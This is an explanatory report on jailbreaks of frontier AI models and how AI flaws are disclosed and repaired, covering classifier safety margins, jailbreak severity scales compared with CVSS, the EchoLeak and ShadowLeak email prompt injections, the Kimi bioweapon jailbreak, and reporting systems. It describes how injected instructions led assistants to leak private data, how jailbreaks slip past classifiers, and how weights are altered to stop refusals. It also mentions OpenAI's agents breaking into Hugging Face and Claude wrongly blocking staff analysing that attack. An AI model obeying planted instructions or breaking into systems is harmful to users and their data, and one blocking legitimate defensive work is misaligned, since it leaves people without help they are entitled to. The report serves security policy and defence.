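| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
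| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Blocking many low-risk requests creates what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly harmful). In a day it sees 100,000 requests related to security, of which 100 are harmful. The developer has to choose the score at which blocking starts, and the results might look like this:

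| Blocking starts at | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 of 100 | 1,000 of 99,900 |
| 40 | 98 of 100 | 8,000 of 99,900 |

The lower threshold stops 18 more harmful requests but also blocks 7,000 more legitimate ones, or about 390 legitimate requests for each additional harmful one stopped. Ratios like this are hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare.

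The margin also limits what a jailbreak can do. If somebody finds a wording that makes any request look 20 points safer, a request for ransomware that would have scored 85 now scores 65, which gets past a threshold of 70 but not one of 40. A request to find a common kind of bug drops from 50 to 30 and gets past both. With the lower threshold, the jailbreak works only on the bug request, which was probably harmless anyway. A universal jailbreak would have to bring the scores of the most harmful requests below the threshold too.

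Anthropic rated the Amazon finding as minor, meaning that the jailbreak got into the margin but not past it. That rating fits the flaws the model identified, since weaker models could find them, but it fits the exploit code less well, because Anthropic's own table lists writing exploits as high-risk. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case.

### What the margin cost

At launch, Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model, and said that many users found the safeguards too broad. The classifier added in July blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more legitimate requests during routine coding and debugging, which are supposed to be in the benign group. Anthropic didn't say how many more.

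The only published number comes from the launch. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, gives a fallback rate (the share of use that the safeguards passed to a weaker model) of under 5%. This is a poor measure of how much the safeguards hinder legitimate security work, because it covers biology and attempts to copy the model as well as cybersecurity, counts justified blocks along with mistaken ones, and predates the stricter classifier. Programmers who work on security all day presumably met far more blocks than the average user.

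Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes how its writer asked Fable 5 to help find recent research on jailbreaks, and the classifier switched him to Opus 4.8.

All blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which makes the benefit of the July change harder to see. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same demonstration. Someone who tries Amazon's technique today may therefore get much the same help from the weaker model, unless its own safeguards prevent it. The new classifier is more useful if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it would have. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in the report, and earlier defences that stopped a known attack often failed once somebody adapted the attack.

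Moussouris had predicted that trying to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders, and it did. She had also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix it. Whether she was right about that depends on how well the classifier handles variations of the technique.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a common standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It had begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and it published an early version when Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

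The level comes from adding up scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 requires answers at the level of an expert, or ones that greatly speed up an expert's work. If many of the answers are wrong and it takes an expert to pick out the good ones, the score falls.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
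- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, since capability gain already covers knowledge of hacking.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets 0.

If a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, reviewers rate it CJS-0 without assigning the other three scores. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

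Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of Java software called Log4j. It let attackers run virtually any code on an affected system, and IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating high. If someone did the same today, the rating would be CJS-0 even though the model behaved the same way, because every scanner now detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

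Measuring severity this way makes sense because when attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in one model hardly slows them down and still inconveniences defenders. However, as the baseline moves, a jailbreak's severity rating can fall without anyone fixing the jailbreak. Moussouris expected many foreign and openly available models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If they do, a jailbreak rated serious this summer could be rated informational by next year, even though attackers as a whole would be better equipped.

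The baseline could also let companies use each other's jailbreaks to excuse their own. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, each with a public jailbreak. If each jailbroken model counts as an available tool when the other is rated, neither jailbreak adds anything, so both score zero, even though fixing both would take the ability away from attackers. FAR.AI argues for a minimum standard on the grounds that everyone's safety depends partly on the weakest leading model, which is in effect an argument against rating each model's jailbreaks separately.

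### The Forum's version and CVSS

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Like the draft, it has four scores, each from 0 to 3, and measures capability gain against a baseline that moves as other tools improve. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then.

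The top scores are defined more precisely than in Anthropic's description. A jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain if it lets the model do about as much as it could without safeguards. It scores 3 for scope if it works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

The Forum also gives capability gain more influence over the result by using it as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. This addresses a weakness in simply adding the scores. Suppose every axis on Anthropic's scale runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that helps attackers only slightly, but is broad, easy and public, could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. One that gives experts a dangerous new ability, but is narrow, difficult and still secret, might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. Anthropic's reviewers could raise the second rating but couldn't lower the first.

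Both scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains CVSS.

| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A technique for getting past a model's cyber safeguards | The same | A flaw in a piece of software |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical | 0.0 to 10.0 |
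| Effect of better tools elsewhere | Rating can fall to zero | Rating can fall to zero | Log4Shell's base score is still 10.0 |

CVSS also uses a more careful method to turn separate judgements into a number. According to CISO2CISO's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and used the comparisons to rank them from least to most severe. This let the experts decide that a combination was worse than its separate parts suggest. A jailbreak scale could use the same method once there are enough known cases to compare.

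Even so, CVSS has been a disappointing guide to which flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency no longer bases federal repair deadlines on CVSS. It now uses a method that considers whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The jailbreak scales rate how easy a technique would be to find and use, but they don't estimate how likely anyone is to use it.

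They also rate the technique regardless of where the model is used. The same jailbreak might embarrass a company if the model answers customers' questions, but do serious damage if it controls the company's servers. Kumari's *Explained* reports Microsoft's view that an incident's severity should depend on its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not on the technique alone.

### Rating the Amazon finding

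On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding is CJS-0 because weaker models could produce the same results, which makes the capability gain zero and ends the scoring. It would also get a zero for capability gain on the Forum's scale for the same reason, but the Forum stresses that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless or mean developers should ignore it.

An official who suspected that the technique could release more of Mythos 5's abilities would have given it a higher score for capability gain, and then the other axes would have counted. Breadth would be above zero, since the technique worked on several flaws. Ease of weaponization is harder to judge, because Moussouris described a manual process with several steps, but Fortune (2026) called the technique simple. Discoverability probably rose, since the technique was in a confidential report on 11 June and news sites had described it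 by 15 June. The dispute itself may have raised this score from near zero to the maximum.

If either scale had existed in June, the two sides would still have disagreed, because their dispute was about capability gain, the one score that can decide the whole rating. But they would have known what to test. Suppose CAISI had collected 50 flaws that Opus 4.8 misses and Mythos 5 finds. If Fable 5 found two of them with Amazon's technique, the jailbreak would be minor. If it found 45, the capability gain would be 3 under the Forum's definition, and the officials would have been right to worry.

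CVSS couldn't have settled the matter, because it would rate each flaw that the model found. If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell today, the flaw would be rated 10.0 even though an attacker would learn nothing new from it.

### Who does the grading

Both jailbreak scales come from the companies whose models they would rate. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. OWASP has its own scoring system for AI flaws, now at version 0.8, though the Resilient Cyber writer is a founding member of that project. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and others, says that when FAR.AI reports a jailbreak, companies listen but dispute its severity and decide on their own when to update their safeguards.

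Capability gain is the easiest score for a developer to skew, because it depends on which flaws and rival models go into the comparison. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose both the comparison models and the outside expert. Its conclusion may still be right. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and staked her reputation on her reading of the report, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* later also reported no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The government was hardly neutral either, since the Defense Secretary had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is helping to write Anthropic's scale.

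Besides a published formula, an independent grader would need a version of the model without its safeguards, which only the developer can provide. The grader has to compare the jailbroken model with that version to measure how much of the model's ability the jailbreak releases.

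## How flaws are reported and repaired

Amazon reportedly took its finding about Claude Fable 5 to the US government before telling Anthropic, and users lost access to the model within about a day. In ordinary software security, someone who finds a flaw usually tells the developer first and keeps it secret during the repair, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This practice suits some AI flaws well and others badly, largely because developers can't repair them all in the same way.

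### Report, embargo, patch

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and reporting it only to the developer, with no deadline. Immediate publication warns users, but it also shows attackers how to exploit the flaw before anyone has a fix. A finder who reports privately with no deadline may wait indefinitely for the developer to fix the flaw.

The finder reports the flaw privately and agrees to an embargo, a limited period, often a few months, during which neither side publishes. The developer reproduces the flaw and writes a patch. The flaw also receives a CVE number, so that people can refer to it unambiguously. Once the patch is ready, the developer publishes an advisory, the finder can publish the details, and users install the patch.

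Many flaws are in components that dozens of companies share, and one finder can hardly contact them all. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has accepted reports, arranged fixes with the affected companies and then published advisories. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, who has found jailbreaks in several leading models, hold it up as an example for AI because no company can indefinitely suppress a finding reported to CERT/CC. The center can also issue CVE numbers for AI flaws, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

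### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. An outsider could have used it to steal data just by sending someone an email. Aim Security reported the flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in January 2025, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025). Information Security Buzz called it the first known attack on a major AI assistant that needed no click from the victim.

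EchoLeak was a prompt injection against Copilot. The attacker sent an email containing instructions. When Copilot retrieved the email, it collected data from elsewhere and put them into a request that the attacker could observe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) traces EchoLeak to a combination of three features: Copilot could read private files, follow instructions in retrieved text, and trigger requests to outside addresses.

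Willison calls this mix of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta", and had already seen such attacks in a dozen products. A developer can stop the theft by removing any one of the three, even if the model still follows the instructions in the email. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Amazon did this for a similar weakness in one of its assistants, Amazon Q for Business, by stopping it from displaying links.

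The same two papers describe related leaks before and after EchoLeak. In the 2024 case, the victim still had to click a link. ShadowLeak, in the table's last row, used instructions hidden in an email sent to the user's Gmail account.

| Leak | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, clickable link | February 2024 | July 2024 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 |
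| ChatGPT Deep Research, ShadowLeak | June 2025 | Early August 2025 |

Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June 2025, and Aim Security released its report the same day, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks. Customers may have little way to check such assurances. In the ShadowLeak case, for example, the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so a company's own monitoring could have missed it.

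Microsoft can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. It gave this one the number CVE-2025-32711 and a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). In both records, the attack requires no account and no action by the victim, so the scores probably differ because of how each rated the possible damage. Microsoft gave the higher score, even though a company has a reason to understate the severity of its own flaws.

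GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces Microsoft's entry, which classifies the flaw as injection, a failure to neutralize special elements in text before another component uses it. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it more narrowly as command injection. The csh crash of 1990 had much the same cause but was far simpler to fix. Microsoft could close the route that EchoLeak used but could not eliminate the whole class of flaw.

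### Two Kimi models

Mindgard, an AI security testing company, had more difficulty with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. In July 2026, Mindgard found a jailbreak that got Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on a BBC report, gives most of the dates.

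| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July | Mindgard emails Moonshot |
| About 3 August | Mindgard writes again |
| 12 September | Mindgard publishes a blog post about the jailbreak |
| September | The BBC asks Moonshot for comment, and Moonshot then contacts Mindgard |

Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard. It was also conducting an internal review, according to Ghosh in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. In an email asking Mindgard for more information, the company said its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests.

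That may be true without contradicting Mindgard, because a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply when jailbroken. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports this pattern in a later Moonshot model. It complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the FAR.AI team used a single fixed attack.

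Mindgard did not show that the models' advice would work, and it withheld the essential details of its method, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*. Withholding those details was sensible, but outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the jailbreak was. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, defended publication by saying that the company had warned Moonshot first.

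Mindgard waited 47 days before publishing, less than the roughly four months Microsoft had taken to fix EchoLeak. But an embargo is meant to give a developer time for a repair, and Mindgard had no sign that Moonshot was working on one. Mindgard left out the key details, so publishing put pressure on Moonshot while giving attackers little help.

Mindgard also believed that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on its computing infrastructure and connect to the internet. This problem is more like EchoLeak, because the operator of those computers can restrict what the model does with them even if the jailbreak still works.

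### Where a jailbreak report can go

Aim Security had an obvious place to report EchoLeak, because company security programmes normally cover data theft. Many don't cover jailbreaks. The table shows the routes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026. A bug bounty is a programme that pays people to report flaws, and an NDA is a non-disclosure agreement.

| Developer | Route for a jailbreak | Terms |
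|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open to anyone | Unpaid, no NDA; finders may publish once they agree on the timing, and may tell other affected developers |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty for accepted applicants | NDA covers even repaired flaws |
| OpenAI, the same weapons | Bug bounty for accepted applicants | NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
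| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | No stated terms |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks fall outside its disclosure programme |

Anthropic opened its cyber channel after the Fable 5 dispute. The channel is much freer than the company's channel for weapons, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect is due more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply.

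Google rewards reports of some prompt attacks. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's security programme defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three, sending reports about harmful content elsewhere. Google argues that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

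Both sides are partly right. Anthropic had a classifier for Amazon's technique running in under three weeks, so a report can lead to a fast repair. But Nasr and colleagues defeated every classifier they tested by adapting their attacks, which supports Google's view that the underlying problem will take longer to fix. A reporting channel is still worth having, because a developer benefits from knowing about a weakness even if it can't cure it. Google's feedback button only records a complaint about one answer, with no room to explain the method that produced the answer.

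Testers could also lose their accounts or face a lawsuit, because searching for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules. Security programmes often offer safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. If a programme excludes jailbreaks, its promise may not cover people who look for them.

Developers have legal worries too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a known risk could help someone sue the developer for negligence. This would give a company a reason to leave reports unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that any company has ignored reports for this reason, and reports would also go unanswered if a safety team were understaffed.

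### How much to keep secret

The case for secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. Publishing a software flaw after it has been patched mainly endangers people who haven't updated, but an attacker may be able to adapt a published jailbreak after the developer blocks it, or use it unchanged on another company's model. Testers also need some unpublished attacks to check whether a repair works on more than the examples the developer has seen.

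Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. Their proposed agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a deadline, and could tell governments and other affected developers immediately. Under the current weapons agreements, someone who finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT and reports it to one company may not be clearly free to warn the other.

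Existing agreements are weakest at getting flaws to the people who could fix them, because a rule meant to keep a jailbreak from criminals can also keep it from those people. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share information about flaws, but the public doesn't know how much they share.

Strict agreements may also drive finders away. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the NDA, and one who was interested in the subject said it was a lot to ask. These comments are weak evidence of how many skilled testers stay away. Those who do may post their jailbreaks on social media, where the developer learns of them when everyone else does.

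Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected company at once and publish statistics on how long repairs take. They also want people who find jailbreaks to receive credit and payment, which would benefit them because both look for jailbreaks. The repair statistics would be valuable whoever published them, because no one outside the companies can now compare their repair times.

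### Security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is dated August 2026 and defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that is widely considered undesirable, that attackers could soon use to do real harm, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about a vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait because the developer is making a genuine effort. It treats flaws such as a chatbot flattering its users separately, because keeping them secret for two months would protect nobody.

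Most other problems, such as flattery, manipulation or hate speech, count as behavioural flaws. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer, considering whether a fix is likely and whether publication would help consumers choose a safer product.

EchoLeak is a security vulnerability under this policy. A strict 60-day limit would have expired by early April 2025, before Microsoft's fix, so the provision for extra time matters.

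Universal jailbreaks are harder to classify. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities, which implies that a specific fix exists, but Google's argument implies that it often doesn't. Whether a fix exists may depend on how much it has to achieve, because developers can usually block the reported technique but have so far had much less success against its variations.

Transluce may make an exception to its rules and skip advance notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has retaliated against researchers. It may also make an exception by withholding dangerous details from its publications, especially when a flaw affects an open-weight model that nobody can patch.

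### One form for many recipients

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, is meant to make reporting easier even if companies don't change their agreements. The idea goes back to a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI, where participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share findings. Longpre and others developed these proposals in a 2025 paper. They defined a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

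For FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues audited 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Only three systems let people report anonymously, eight coordinated with other organizations, and nine allowed public disclosure. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many AI researchers didn't know that the developers' channels existed. Few systems gave guidance on reporting child sexual abuse material, where even submitting evidence can be illegal.

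Someone who finds a flaw that affects Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and who also wants to inform CERT/CC, has to complete four forms with at least 30 required fields in total. The FLARE-AI form has six. Suppose a tester finds that three companies' assistants reveal a user's calendar when they read a certain kind of invitation. On the form, the tester first states whether the flaw has already caused harm (no), whether someone with bad intentions could use it (yes), and whether it involves child sexual abuse material (no). A yes to the last question would send the tester to the proper authorities instead.

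The form then adds questions about malicious use, because an attacker could use the flaw. A report can have up to 30 fields, including the optional ones. Developers told Longpre's team that they need to know the model's version and how and from where the tester reached it, since Claude alone is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. On most existing forms, testers identify the model only by name.

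FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other software can read and suggests recipients, which in this example might be the three developers, CERT/CC and an incident database. The tester can choose among them or just download the file. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports by default, which avoids building a collection of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal.

FLARE-AI is so far a demonstration. When it opened on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). For other recipients, it produced a report and a list of places to send it. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, but nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

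FLARE-AI also can't make a developer respond. Longpre's team consulted mostly North American and European organizations, and none of the AI developers on its list was Chinese. FLARE-AI might not have got Mindgard a quicker answer from Moonshot, but it could have helped Mindgard alert CERT/CC and the sites that host Moonshot's models at the same time, once those connections worked.

### Four kinds of repair

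A flaw report is useful only if it can lead to action. The cases include only one example of each of four kinds of repair, so the comparison is rough.

| Repair | Example | Time taken | Side effects | Did the fault return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code patch | EchoLeak | About 4 months | None reported | A similar leak appeared in another company's product |
| Retraining | KataGo and the ring attack | About 5 months | A related defence weakened ordinary play | Yes, with rings of a different shape |
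| Added classifier | Fable 5 | Under 3 weeks | More blocks on routine programming | No published test on variations |
| Restricted access | Fable 5 | About 5 hours | Everyone lost the model | The flaw remained until Anthropic added the classifier |

A code patch usually changes the software around the model, not the model itself. A patch that stops the program from contacting an outside address works every time, and an engineer can confirm this with a test. This is the most dependable repair, but it works only when the harm requires some action outside the conversation. When a jailbreak produces dangerous instructions, the harm is in the answer itself, so the developer has no separate action to block.

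Retraining changes weights that the model uses for other tasks, so it can damage unrelated skills. It is also hard to know what the model has learned from the new examples, as when KataGo was retrained on positions with ring-shaped groups of stones.

A classifier is a faster fix because the developer can add it without changing the model. But the unchanged model can still do whatever the classifier is meant to prevent, so anything the classifier misses gets through. Even Anthropic's classifier, which blocks nearly every attempt with Amazon's technique, could fail against someone who kept trying, unless Anthropic noticed and closed the account.

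Safeguards can also mistakenly block people who are responding to an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff tried to use Claude to analyse the attack. Claude's safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the staff turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

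Restricting access is the fastest repair but the least precise. It makes most sense as a way to gain time for another repair, as it did with Fable 5. A developer can also restrict access selectively, by closing the accounts of users who misuse a model or by letting only verified defenders use its most dangerous abilities.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Classifiers and access restrictions work on a hosted model because every request passes through the developer's computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. After that, the developer can't screen requests or revoke access, as *Media Monitor* (2026) notes in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

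Companies can't recall ordinary software either, but most users install security patches because the flaw puts them in danger. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants to keep the old version. A developer can release a safer model, and responsible companies that run the old one may switch to it, but attackers will keep the copies they have.

People with their own copy of a model may not need a jailbreak, since they can alter its weights so that it stops refusing. Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models altered by one recent method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that the creator of a tool that automates this process said people had used it to make over 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13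 million times in total. The figures are his own, and one person may account for many downloads. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Supporters of open models argue that openness makes flaws easier to find and repair. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made this case in a letter and added that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. The trouble Hugging Face had with closed models supports the point about defenders. The claim about repair is true of later versions and of operators who want the fix, but not of copies kept because they are unsafe.

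The best time to repair an open model is before its weights are public. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That left outsiders 11 days to test the model, report any flaws and wait for a fix. Mindgard sent its first email on the last of those days. Moonshot later released the weights, TechInformed reported. An embargo normally ends when a patch is ready, but no patch will reach every copy of K3, so anyone who finds a dangerous flaw in it may have to keep the details secret indefinitely.
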